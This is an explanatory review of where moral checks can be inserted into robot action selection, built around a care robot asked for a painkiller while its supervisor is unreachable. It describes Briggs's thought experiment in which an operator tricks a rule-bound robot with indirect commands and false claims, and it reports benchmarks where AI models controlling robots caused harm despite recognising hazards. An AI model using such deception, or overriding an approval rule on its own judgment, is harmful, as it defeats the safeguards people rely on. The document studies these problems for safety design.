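# Where moral competence can be added to a robot's action selection to prevent harm

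## How a robot gets from sensing to acting, and what moral competence adds

Action selection is the step between sensing and moving, in which a robot decides what to do next from what it senses, what it knows and what people have told it. Much robotics research has tried to make this step safe in a narrow sense, so that the robot finishes its task without hitting anything. But robots that fetch medicine, lift patients or tidy kitchens can also do harm in other ways, such as obeying a bad instruction or doing nothing when someone needs help. Since the 2000s, some researchers have therefore tried to give robots moral competence, meaning the capacities to represent norms, recognise when they apply, act on them, judge violations and explain themselves. A norm here is a rule that forbids, permits or requires an action or state in a given context.

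A robot has several stages of processing between its camera and its motors, and a designer has to add any capacity for moral competence at one or more of them. An intervention point is a stage where an added capacity can change what the robot does. These points differ in how much information the robot has at that stage, how much time remains, and how many alternatives it still has.

### From a goal to a turn of the wrist

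In outline, a robot interprets the scene and the instruction, makes a plan, predicts the outcome, chooses an action, sends commands to its motors and monitors the result. Few robots have separate software for each stage, and even fewer go through the stages just once and in order.

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes "sense-plan-act", the design that dominated robotics until about 1985. A sensing system built a model of the world, a planner turned the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. If a step had an unexpected result, the robot carried out the remaining steps in the wrong circumstances, and researchers ended up chasing their robots to reach the emergency stop. Rodney Brooks's 1986 alternative, the subsumption architecture, connected sensors to motors through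 layers of simple behaviours and used almost no planning. It was fast but poor at long or complicated tasks. Around 1990, at least three groups arrived more or less independently at a compromise that combined a slow planner, a fast controller and a sequencer between them.

In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) use a three-level model of this kind to represent most existing robots, though they acknowledge that it omits the details of individual robots. Lecturers at the Czech Technical University give typical time scales for the levels.

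| Level | What the robot settles there | A delivery robot | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | What to achieve | Deliver the package to room 221 | Minutes |
| Tasks | Which steps lead there | Follow the corridor; open the door | A few seconds |
| Actions | Which joints and wheels move, and how | Raise the arm; turn the wrist | Under a second |

Information also has to travel upwards. In the office mail robot of Stanford's *Robot System Architectures*, a set of course notes, the lowest level reports to the level above when it cannot open a locked door. Gat argues that because low-level software will sometimes fail, engineers should build it to detect its own failures and leave recovery to the other levels. Likewise, if the lowest level cannot detect that the arm is hurting someone, the levels that could choose a different action will not receive that information.

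Another of Gat's rules limits where a moral check can go. The sequencer should not run any computation that is slow relative to how fast the robot's surroundings change, which usually rules out searching through options or predicting their outcomes. A check that simulates the outcome of each option therefore belongs in the planner or in a separate process.

### When one network does most of the work

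Many newer robots do not have these levels as separate parts. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements. Engineers start from a model that has learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, distinguishes three designs that differ greatly in where engineers can intervene.

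A monolithic model, such as RT-2, OpenVLA or π0, uses a single network to turn the scene and the instruction into movements, without separate steps for interpretation, planning, choosing an action and issuing motor commands. Prediction is mostly absent. Only two of the 22 models that Kadam and Parsa compare in detail forecast what the robot will observe next. A dual-system model, such as GR00T N1, joins a slow network for seeing and reasoning to a fast one for moving, but the data passed between them are internal numbers that nobody can read as a plan. In a hierarchical model, one network produces a readable intermediate step, either a short command in ordinary language or a drawn path, and another network carries it out.

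*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot-learning techniques, defines end-to-end models partly as those whose competence nobody can edit or audit after training. This is true of the purest end-to-end models but overstated for some others. π0.5 is a single network, but it writes out a subtask in words before it moves, and MolmoAct sketches its intended path, which a person can alter.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies hierarchical systems in which a planner hands such commands to a vision-language-action model. If the model returns control to the planner on a fixed timer, the paper recommends an interval of roughly four to eight seconds. A designer could put a gate at that handover: a check that can let an instruction, plan or movement through, block it or send it back. The gate would have readable text to check every few seconds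 but not the movement itself, so it could miss an arm doing something harmful under a harmless command. In the paper's tests, the worst performer among the control models was a small one with extra training in the test simulation, probably because that training had made it worse at following instructions.

RT-2 produces an output one to three times a second and OpenVLA about six times, which is too slow for smooth motion. Most recent models for handling objects therefore output a "chunk" of several future actions at once. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk and can control a robot at up to 50 commands a second. In one common scheme, the robot continues its current chunk while the network computes the next, and the network treats the actions that will run during that time as fixed. A new decision then reaches the motors only after those actions finish, unless a separate component stops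 them.

### What moral competence consists of

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz developed the most widely used account of moral competence in robots, which starts from what ordinary people expect of one another. Their paper *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* lists five elements of moral competence. Their later paper *Learning How to Behave* groups these into two constituents (norms and moral vocabulary) and three activities (judgment, action and communication).

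Moral competence is built on norms, and human norms are hard to program. They depend on context (different norms apply in an office and a bathroom), they change as people observe what others expect and punish, and their ranking shifts between settings. A concrete rule against eating with one's fingers may serve a principle of politeness, which serves a value such as respect. Moral vocabulary consists of the concepts and words for norms, violations, and responses such as blaming, excusing and forgiving.

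Judgment begins with detecting that an event breaks a norm. Working out how much blame someone deserves is harder, because it depends on what the person caused, what they intended and what they could have done instead. For example, when a woman walks out of a shop in a t-shirt she has not paid for, most people will call it theft if she needed a shirt, but it is an accident if she forgot to take it off in the fitting room. Moral action means choosing among options, with norms guiding and constraining the choice. Communication covers criticizing others and explaining oneself. People expect an explanation to give reasons for a deliberate violation and causes for an accidental one.

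An agent can have some of these elements without the rest. Young children recognise many norm violations but still struggle to fit norms into their own plans. Similarly, robot software that recognises danger very well prevents no harm unless its output reaches a stage that can change the robot's action. Malle and Scheutz also distinguish moral competence from moral agency, which involves disputes about consciousness and free will, so engineers can build moral competence in parts. They do not think anyone can program the whole human network of norms into a robot in advance, so robots will have to learn the norms of the places where they work.

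The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sorts machines by the role ethics plays in them. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has precautions built into its design, such as a cash machine that checks the balance and limits the daily withdrawal. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about many kinds of situation and can reach a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness and free will, but Moor advises robot designers not to wait for such agents.

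A robot can be both an implicit and an explicit ethical agent. A limit on how hard its arm may press makes it implicit, and it is also explicit if it consults and weighs stored rules about medicines. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) prefer implicit agents wherever they suffice, because engineers can examine the moral choices while they build the machine. They see explicit ethics as the only option where the setting is too complex or unpredictable for engineers to do this.

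Built-in precautions may not prevent harm in situations the designers did not foresee. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz imagines a warehouse robot that injures a worker even though its obstacle avoidance works as designed. The robot stops abruptly as the worker dashes past, and the worker runs into it.

### The medicine and the broken connection

The example used for every stage is a robot from *Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle, 2014) that looks after a largely immobile person at home. The robot prepares food, makes sure the person takes the prescribed medicine, and alerts a remote supervisor if the person's health gets worse. It must keep the person's pain as low as possible, and it must get the supervisor's permission before giving any medicine.

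After a very bad night, the patient is in severe pain. The robot detects the pain in the patient's face and offers to help them into a more comfortable position. The patient asks for a painkiller instead. The robot calls the supervisor repeatedly but cannot get through because the wireless connection is down. According to its own information, the painkiller is appropriate and would have no side effects.

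This is a morally charged situation, one in which the robot's action or inaction could harm someone or break a norm. Scheutz and Malle also consider it a moral dilemma, because every available option breaks some norm. Giving the medicine violates the duty to get permission, and withholding it violates the duty to relieve pain. They don't think such cases are unusual, since an order to act or not to act is enough to create a dilemma whenever both would hurt somebody. They suggest that a human carer would decide based on the severity of the pain, sympathy, willingness to set strict orders aside, and whether the supervisor would accept the explanation afterwards.

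An added capacity can change what this robot does in five ways.

- Block. A gate stops the robot from handing over medicine without permission. The robot then needs a fallback action, something to do in place of its blocked first choice. Scheutz traces the difficulty: forbid the action and the robot may just wait; forbid waiting as well, and there may be no permitted option left.
- Modify. The robot keeps the action and changes how it carries it out, say by turning the patient over more slowly and with less force. Ronald Arkin's architecture for ethical robots includes a component of this type, which, according to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), constrains unethical plans until they yield acceptable behaviour.
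- Add an option. Vanderelst and Winfield give their ethical layer, a separate module that supervises the robot's controller, a part that generates alternatives. If it predicts that opening the door to room 221 will hit someone, it can propose a warning first. For the care robot, a new option might be a call to a neighbour over the landline.
- Reorder options. In the design that *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) sets out, the robot simulates all its available actions and scores the results. Bumping into a person normally scores badly. If the person is about to fall into a hole, it can become the best choice.
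- Ask a person. The rule about permission is already an intervention of this sort, and the example shows its weak spot. The patient is still there to ask, though, about how strong the pain is and what they have already taken.

Designers can chain several methods of preventing harm together. Scheutz and Malle changed the part of their robot software that carries out scripts so that it compares each step with a list of forbidden actions. If a step is on the list, the software looks for a permitted alternative. If there is none, it uses a moral reasoner to determine whether to override the ban. *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) describes a system that also records the robot's actions, and this record can be used to justify them later.

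The medicine case has something to decide at every intervention point.

| Intervention point | In the medicine case |
|---|---|
| Recognising the situation | The robot has to register, from a face and a request, that someone is suffering and that a norm about medicine applies |
| Checking the instruction | The request calls for a permission the robot does not have |
| Checking the plan | The route from cupboard to bedside includes a step that the norm forbids until the supervisor agrees |
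| Predicting consequences | The robot compares an hour of waiting with a dose now |
| Choosing when norms conflict | Every remaining option breaks a norm, and one norm has to give way |
| Blocking or changing the movement | The arm is bringing a tablet and a glass of water towards the patient |
| Changing course and accounting for it | The connection returns halfway through, or the patient starts to choke; later the supervisor wants an explanation |
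| Inside a learned model | One network produces the reach for the tablets directly, so the norm has to be in the network |

### Early checks and late checks

When the patient first asks for a painkiller, the robot has minutes to decide what to do. It can ask questions, offer to move the pillows, retry the call or try another number. But it has little information about what will happen. The supervisor may answer the next call, and the box in the cupboard may hold the wrong tablets. Early moral checks share the problem Gat described in slow planners, because an approval relies on information that may be out of date by the time the robot moves. A check can miss a harmful action, as when the patient rolls into the path of the arm after the plan is approved, or raise a false alarm and block a harmless one.

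Once the arm is moving, the robot has far better information but almost no time to use it. It can measure where the patient's hand is and how fast the glass is approaching, but at 50 commands a second it has only 20 milliseconds between commands. A check that took as long as one OpenVLA output, about 170 milliseconds, would come eight commands late. Checks at this level therefore tend to be short calculations about distance, speed and force. They can do little except stop or alter the movement, and they cannot find another way to ease the patient's pain. Stopping can also be dangerous, as the warehouse worker example shows. If the arm freezes while holding a full glass above someone lying on their back, that person is still at risk.

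Simulation gives an early check some of the information that would otherwise be available only to a late one. Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical layer contains a model of the robot's own controller, so it can translate a goal into tasks and the tasks into movements, then simulate them before the robot acts. This takes computing time, which they limit by using crude physics and considering only a few options. It also requires a model of how nearby people will behave, which the journal version, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), describes as potentially the most challenging part to build. If that model is wrong, the early check will be wrong too.

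A designer has fewer places to add moral competence in a monolithic vision-language-action model. The designer can check the instruction before it enters the model and the commands after they come out. Between those points there is no list of options to reorder and no plan to send back, unless the builders have trained the network to write one.

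## Recognising that a situation is morally charged

A norm requiring a robot to relieve pain has no effect until the robot detects that a person is in pain. Every later check also depends on what the robot detects. A planner cannot apply the norms of a sickroom if the robot has mistaken the room for a kitchen, and a simulation that omits a sleeping cat will predict no harm to it. Scheutz lists detecting a morally charged context first among the open questions for robot builders. A robot that fails to detect harm also cannot learn from it. Scheutz gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up while a cat is sitting on it. The frightened cat jumps off and sprains its ankle, and the robot will do the same thing next time.

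### A perfect reasoner with the wrong facts

Early machine ethics systems assumed that the robot already had the morally relevant facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. Gordon Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that this leaves out much of the problem. Even a perfect ethical reasoner will choose wrongly if it perceives the facts incorrectly, and someone who wants the robot to misbehave can deliberately give it false ones.

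Briggs argues this with a thought experiment in which the ethics are so simple that a failure could not come from the robot's moral reasoning. The robot's only rule is never to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The operator wants a red tower knocked down, but it belongs to somebody else.

The first robot refuses a direct order to knock over the red tower of cans. The operator then steers it to face the tower and tells it to go straight. The robot knocks the tower over because it has no rule linking forward movement to falling towers. A programmer can add one, but would then need more rules for a tower hidden behind another, or for one that topples onto its neighbour. A robot with enough of these rules could spend all its time working out how people might be tricking it.

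The operator can also trick the robot by lying. When the operator says that the sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, an improved robot accepts the claim. Briggs's next version ranks its own sensors above the operator's word, so the operator says that the owner has given the tower away, which no sensor can check. The last version stops accepting claims from anyone who has given it a forbidden order. The operator can no longer trick it, but an honest user who mixes up two towers can't explain the mistake, and the robot becomes useless.

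Briggs suggests that the robot ask whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the command will do, and still wants it done. The robot then has to judge whether the answers are true, a problem Briggs does not claim to have solved. Doctors face a similar problem when people addicted to painkillers ask for a prescription. The care robot would face it if its patient said the supervisor had already agreed by phone.

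A few counterexamples are enough to show, without an experiment, that good moral reasoning is not sufficient, but they do not establish how often perception fails in practice.

### From sensor readings to moral facts

To apply norms about things like knives, patients and pain, a robot's software has to interpret the brightness values from its camera. It picks out features (a sharp edge, a grimace), labels them, and turns the labels into statements that a rule can use. Each step can go wrong, so it helps to attach a certainty score to each statement.

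Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, describe a kitchen robot. Their system is part of DIARC, the robot architecture from Scheutz's laboratory, and it looks for affordances, the uses an object offers. Someone asks the robot for something to cut a tomato. According to a stored rule, a person in a kitchen can cut with a sharp-edged object. The vision software is 95% certain that the knife has a sharp edge, the robot is fully certain that it is in a kitchen, and the rule has a certainty of 80%. Multiplying these gives 0.95 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.76.

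The system records the result as an interval from 0.76 to 1. The lower number measures how strongly the evidence supports the statement, and the upper number measures how plausible the statement remains given any evidence against it. An interval from 0 to 1 means that the robot has no evidence either way. A single probability of 50% could mean either that or strong evidence on both sides.

A designer must then decide how high the score has to be before a norm takes effect. (Arkin's ethical governor, which vets an action after the robot has chosen it, uses such scores too.) Some researchers fix the threshold in advance. In *WAtcher* (2026), which compares hazard detectors for robot arms, a hazard probability of at least 0.5 from a general-purpose model counts as a detection. For a robot at work, that threshold makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Let p be the probability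 that the situation is charged, M the harm from a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Responding is better than carrying on when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the case when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that overlooking severe pain is 19 times as bad as asking a needless question. The robot should then ask when the probability of pain exceeds 1 in 20. Waking the supervisor with a needless phone call at night would be worse than asking a needless question, so the robot should require a higher probability of pain before calling.

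### Handing over the knife

The kitchen robot must now pick up the knife and carry it over. Holding the blade and offering the handle is usually better, but this knife is dirty, so the system chooses to grip the handle. The robot is about to carry the knife toward a person without warning. To check whether that is acceptable, the system uses the Structure Mapping Engine, a program that compares situations by who does what to whom, even when the objects differ. The system has three stored cases for comparison.

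| Stored case | Acceptable? | Similarity to the knife approach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone comes up behind a person without warning and hits them with a baseball bat | No | 0.4465 |
| Someone comes up behind a person without warning and surprises them with flowers | Yes | 0.4285 |
| Someone carrying a hot saucepan warns people while passing behind them | Yes | 0.2910 |

The closest match is an attack, so the system looks for a milder way to do the same thing and adds a warning before the robot moves. The saucepan case then becomes the closest match, and the robot may proceed. If no change to the plan helps, the system returns an error.

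Sarathy and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept, with one worked example and no trials with people. The system's verdict depends only on the closest case, and the bat case was closer than the flowers case by only 0.018, in scores that the paper describes as having no particular scale. If the flowers case had been closer, the system would have let the robot walk up silently with the knife.

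### Norms that change with the room

A robot can also use its location to determine which norms apply. Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, built a system that does this with a laser scanner, which measures distances in all directions and works even in poor light. Software divides the resulting cloud of points into small cubes and identifies the place from the cubes and features it has learned are most distinctive. It then sends a label such as "corridor" to the planner.

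The test covered a corridor, a laboratory, a study room and a washroom. In each, a person tells the robot to report who is there. This takes three steps: make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture, and report. One norm forbids taking pictures in the washroom. The planner produced the three steps everywhere except the washroom, where it reported that taking a picture was incompatible with the place. The researchers played back scans recorded earlier to avoid gathering students during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the robot did not carry out the plans.

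A room label can activate the right norm, but the paper gives no figure for how often the label is wrong. If the software mistook a washroom for a study room, the robot would take the picture. A designer could reduce this risk by applying the strictest norms of any room the robot might plausibly be in. Even with a correct label, the robot could invade someone's privacy, for example by photographing a person changing clothes in the laboratory.

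### How well vision-language models recognise hazards

In both of these systems, people have to write down in advance which facts matter. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text, can assess scenes that nobody has listed. The best models of late 2026 recognise most household hazards when someone asks about them, but they do much worse while controlling a robot.

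Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, built 91 simulated scenes in which following the instruction causes harm, such as closing a microwave door while a cat is in the way. In November 2026, they tested 12 models, including the flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tested each model in two settings, one where they only asked it whether the instruction was risky and another where it controlled a robot arm and could refuse.

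| Model (year) | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger when acting | Caused harm when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna (2026) | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 48.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |

Llama 4 Maverick did little harm mainly because it failed at most of the tasks. In about half of the harmful episodes across all 12 models, the model's written thoughts never mentioned the victim or the hazard. This is imperfect evidence, because the models wrote their thoughts after choosing their actions. But reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut harm from 37.4% to 30.4% of episodes, which suggests that the models often had the relevant knowledge and did not use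 it.

Poisoning was the hardest category, with harm in 61.1% of episodes. The instruction was only to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. Claude Fable 5.2 placed medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby", so it recognised the danger of moving too close to the baby but missed the danger of poisoning. A care robot that handles tablets could easily make the same mistake.

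The high scores on the direct question should also be read with some caution, because Chang and colleagues asked it only about harmful instructions. A model that called every instruction risky would have scored 100%.

Researchers disagree about whether the main weakness is in seeing the hazard or in judging it. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), the best model with downloadable weights detected an average of 39.5% of household hazards from images alone, and the best closed model 52.5%. Adding metadata about the scene raised these averages by 22.1% and 40.0%, which suggests that the main weakness is vision. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) suggests that it is judgment. The three models it tested judged an unsafe image to be safe in 78 cases, but in 61 of these they correctly answered a question about what the image showed. Part of the difference may be that such a question tells the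 model where to look, and a robot in a cluttered kitchen doesn't get that hint.

Recognising physical danger is harder for AI models in video than in text. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on their ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. The three models averaged 92.3% accuracy at identifying the likely type of injury in written scenarios. On videos, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% lower and that of GPT-5 was 40% lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell less. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones.

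A warning also has to come at the right time. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.1% of the videos and Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 93.6%. But GPT-5.1 warned before any visible move towards danger in 37.9% of the videos, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 66.9%. The best time to warn is after the danger becomes visible and while it can still be prevented. GPT-5.1 warned then in only 13.9% of the videos, and Claude Opus 4.1 in 14.8%. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

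### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms matter so much because morally charged situations are rare. Suppose that 1% of the scenes a robot meets are charged, and that its detector flags 95% of these but also 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 scenes, it would flag 95 of the 100 charged ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, would be correct.

Tests with many hazards can hide this problem. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026), the 2024 model GPT-4o found 18 of the 19 hazards that the researchers placed in a scene and produced four false positives. It missed a gas cylinder behind another object and reported a container of flammable liquid that did not exist. Most of its alarms were right, but the same tendency to report nonexistent hazards would make most of them wrong in a home with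 one hazard a week.

Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. These numbers are also illustrative, again for 10,000 scenes of which 100 are morally charged.

| Threshold | Charged scenes caught | Harmless scenes flagged | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 20% | 1 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 5 | 495 | 16% |
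| High | 80% | 1% | 20 | 99 | 45% |

Only a better detector reduces missed risks and false alarms at once. *PaSBench-Video* (June 2026) tested safety warnings on streaming video and found that no model caught a large share of the risks without a proportional rise in false alarms. Every model gave a well-timed warning that named the right risk in at most 20% of the videos. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examines false alarms on construction sites that occur when a model's expectations about which things appear together outweigh what the image shows about where they are.

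An alarm that is right 16% of the time can still be useful. If the robot should ask about pain at a probability of 5%, 16% is more than enough to justify a question. If a needless abrupt stop with a hot drink is half as bad as a miss, the formula gives a threshold of 33%, so 16% is not enough to justify stopping. The harm from frequent false alarms also builds up. Briggs, in *Blame, What is it Good For?*, imagines a robot that guards sheep and calls the townsfolk when it detects a wolf. After repeated false alarms, they are less likely to believe it, so its plan for protecting the sheep is less likely to work.

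### When to take a second look

A robot that is unsure can gather more information before it responds. In the illustrative example, suppose a second detector, just as accurate as the first, checks the 590 alarms. It would confirm about 90 of the true alarms and 25 of the false ones, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be right, but it would also reject about five true ones. This works only if the two detectors make their errors independently. Running the same model twice on the same picture would mostly repeat its mistakes, so a new camera angle or a question to the patient is more useful.

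Pu and colleagues built a monitor that checks video more closely when it is uncertain. A small, fast model labels each frame green, yellow or red. While the label is green, the monitor samples one frame a second. A yellow label raises the rate to five frames a second and starts a larger, slower model, while the fast model keeps running and can still stop the robot. A red label stops the robot immediately. The monitor warned too early in 24.9% of the videos, fewer than GPT-5.1, but it warned within the best window in only 15.1%. Its average delay was 3.1 seconds, compared with 6.25 seconds for a large model alone. That may be fast enough when a pan has been left on a lit burner, but it is too slow when a glass is already tipping over.

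An intermediate label like yellow can also give the robot more time to act. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026), the models rarely detected a state that was already unsafe, but several gave warnings before a large proportion of the unsafe events.

More information is worth getting if it could change what the robot does and if getting it does less harm than acting on the current guess. The care robot loses little by asking the patient where it hurts. If the patient may be choking, the robot should call for help before looking more closely. Looking can also break a norm, as when the robot would have to take its camera into the washroom to find out whether someone has fallen. Scheutz describes a military transport robot that is carrying wounded soldiers when others call for rescue from behind enemy lines. A detour to assess the enemy's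 strength would help the robot decide whether to attempt the rescue, but would endanger the wounded on board.

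## Checking an instruction before planning

A robot can refuse, question or accept a request as soon as it understands it, before planning anything. Stopping a harmful task takes the least effort at this point, although the robot still has little information about what the task will involve.

### Five questions before the robot agrees

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts a command. The table turns each into a question and gives a reply for when the condition fails. The replies about the squat, the mug and the knife come from *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022), which used later versions of the same software. The case of the two patients comes from *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and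 colleagues, 2026), and its reply is only an illustration.

| Question | How it can fail | What the robot says |
|---|---|---|
| Do I know how to do it? | The robot has no script for the task | "Sorry, I do not know how to do that." |
| Am I physically able to? | Someone asks a robot without legs to squat | "I cannot do a squat because I cannot crouch down." |
| Should I do it now? | A patient asks for water while another shows signs of cardiac arrest | "I have to help someone else first." |
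| Does this person have the authority? | Someone asks for a colleague's mug | "I should not give you the mug because it belongs to Ravenna." |
| Does a norm forbid it? | Someone tells the robot to let go of a knife it is holding up in front of them | "I should not release it, because releasing it is unsafe." |

Briggs and Scheutz's software translates the command "walk forward" into a statement that the person wants the robot to have moved one metre. The robot looks for a script that would achieve this. It then adopts the goal if its role obliges it to and no principle permits it to decline. A supervisor can give ordinary commands, but only an administrator can set certain goals. The demonstration's only principle permits a robot to decline anything that could harm someone or the robot itself.

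A person told a small humanoid robot at the edge of a raised surface to walk forward. The robot refused because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the command, the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot agreed and walked.

A check on an instruction can use only information the robot already has. The first command passed the checks on role and norms, and the robot refused it only after its walking script switched on the sonar sensors, which detected the edge. By the second command the robot had this information, so the norm blocked the goal directly.

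The promise worked because the rule about edges allows exceptions and the robot believed the person. By contrast, the robot in one of Scheutz and colleagues' demonstrations accepts claims it cannot verify only from people it trusts. It has no rear sensors and refuses to walk backward. When the person says that the area behind it is safe, it answers that it cannot know this "because I do not trust you". If an untrusted patient said that the supervisor had agreed by phone, a robot with this rule would reject the claim whether or not it was true.

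Scheutz and colleagues also moved the check on the speaker's authority to the start. A supermarket robot need not work out whether it could accompany a stranger to their car if the stranger has no right to ask. They made an exception for good advice, such as a stranger's warning that an aisle is blocked.

If a robot stops at the first check an instruction fails, it may give the wrong reason for refusing. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues imagine that Alice asks a robot for Bob's backpack so that she can guess the password to his computer. If the robot replies only that its arm motors are too weak, it implies that a stronger robot would have helped. In their experiment, people chose replies to commands that were both wrong and difficult, ranging from pushing an empty cup onto someone to throwing hot coffee at them. The results suggest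 that the robot should consistently give the moral reason, so it should check the instruction against its norms even after finding that it cannot do the task.

### How SafeGate screens a command

Briggs and Scheutz's robot can apply only rules that someone has written for it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that has a language model look for hazards in any command and then uses fixed rules to decide what to do about them. SafeGate's categories come from two international safety standards, one for personal care robots and one for machinery.

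The model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person and a statement of what the robot can do. It analyses the command on three levels, first from the words alone, then with the scene added, then with the person added. On each level it looks for four types of hazard. Physical hazards injure people or damage things, and psychological hazards include causing fear and invading privacy. Operational hazards arise when the task exceeds what the robot can do safely, and consequential hazards arise when the action goes well but leaves something dangerous behind. For the request for a painkiller, the 12 combinations of level and hazard type might look like this.

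| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Too large a dose is poisonous | The request reveals an illness | The robot may take the wrong box | The drug goes on working after the robot has left |
| Environment | The robot could spill water near an electric blanket | A visitor could overhear | The room is too dark to read labels | The open box stays within a child's reach |
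| User | The patient may have taken a dose already | Being questioned may embarrass the patient | The patient may be unable to sit up | A drowsy patient may fall |

For each hazard, the model records how severe it is, whether it is preventable, and how confident the model is. It also lists missing facts and marks those critical to the decision. It is instructed to flag anything unknown about the person and never to assume that the unknown is safe.

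SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template from a human-written library. Each template lists the conditions that would prevent that kind of hazard, with blanks that SafeGate fills with the objects in the command. SafeGate then makes its decision without a language model, by going through six rules in a fixed order and applying the first one that fits. A hazard counts as severe here if the model rates it as high or critical.

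1. Reject the command if a severe hazard is unpreventable, as with an order to throw a knife at someone.
2. Ask a question if it is unclear whether a severe hazard is preventable.
3. Defer the command and request a new template if any hazard has none.
4. Ask a question if a critical fact is missing.
5. Ask a question if the model is unsure about a hazard of critical severity.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

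### The missing fact in the medicine case

Suppose the library has a template for giving medicine, but the robot has no record of when the patient last took a painkiller. An overdose is a severe hazard, but a limit on the dose would prevent it, so the first rule does not apply. The second would apply only if the hazard analysis left doubt that a limit was enough. The third does not apply because the library has a template. The fourth applies because the time and size of the last dose are critical and missing, so the robot asks the patient whether they have taken any painkillers tonight. SafeGate can then repeat the hazard analysis with the answer. If the patient took a full dose an hour ago, the model might rate the overdose as unpreventable, and SafeGate would reject the request under the first rule.

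The question about the last dose doesn't resolve the missing permission. Obi and colleagues restrict SafeGate to foreseeable hazards, so its cascade has no rule about who has authority. A designer could add "the supervisor has agreed" to the medicine template as a condition for handing over a tablet. But while the connection is down, no plan could meet that condition, so SafeGate would reject the request and the patient would stay in pain. SafeGate checks for the hazards of carrying out a command, and none of its 12 cells covers the harm of refusing one.

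If the library had no template for medicine, the third rule would stop the request before the robot could ask about the last dose. Even if the patient volunteered that information, somebody would still have to write the template first. SafeGate prompts the user to write it, which is a lot to expect of someone in severe pain.

### The contract for an accepted task

After the gate authorises a command, SafeGate combines the conditions from the matched templates into a three-part task safety contract. The medicine examples are illustrative.

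- Invariants must hold at every point in the task. The robot never holds more than one dose.
- Guards must hold before a particular action. Before the robot hands over the tablet, the label matches the prescription and the patient is sitting up.
- Abort conditions halt the robot immediately. A child comes within reach of the tablets.

The planner receives the contract as instructions in ordinary language. SafeGate then tests the finished plan against the contract step by step, and rejects the command if repeated attempts to repair the plan fail. While the robot works, SafeGate tests guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both before and after.

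A violation halts the robot, and SafeGate then blocks every further action, so the planner cannot overrule the halt. The block also prevents the robot from moving a full glass away from above the patient. Because the tests run between actions, they could miss a danger that arises during a long movement.

### What the tests found

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 synthetic commands, using the 2024 model GPT-4o for its hazard analysis. They compared it with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each judging commands directly from a single prompt. They also compared it with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier safety systems that check for violations of explicit constraints and cannot ask questions.

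| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands questioned | Ambiguous commands questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
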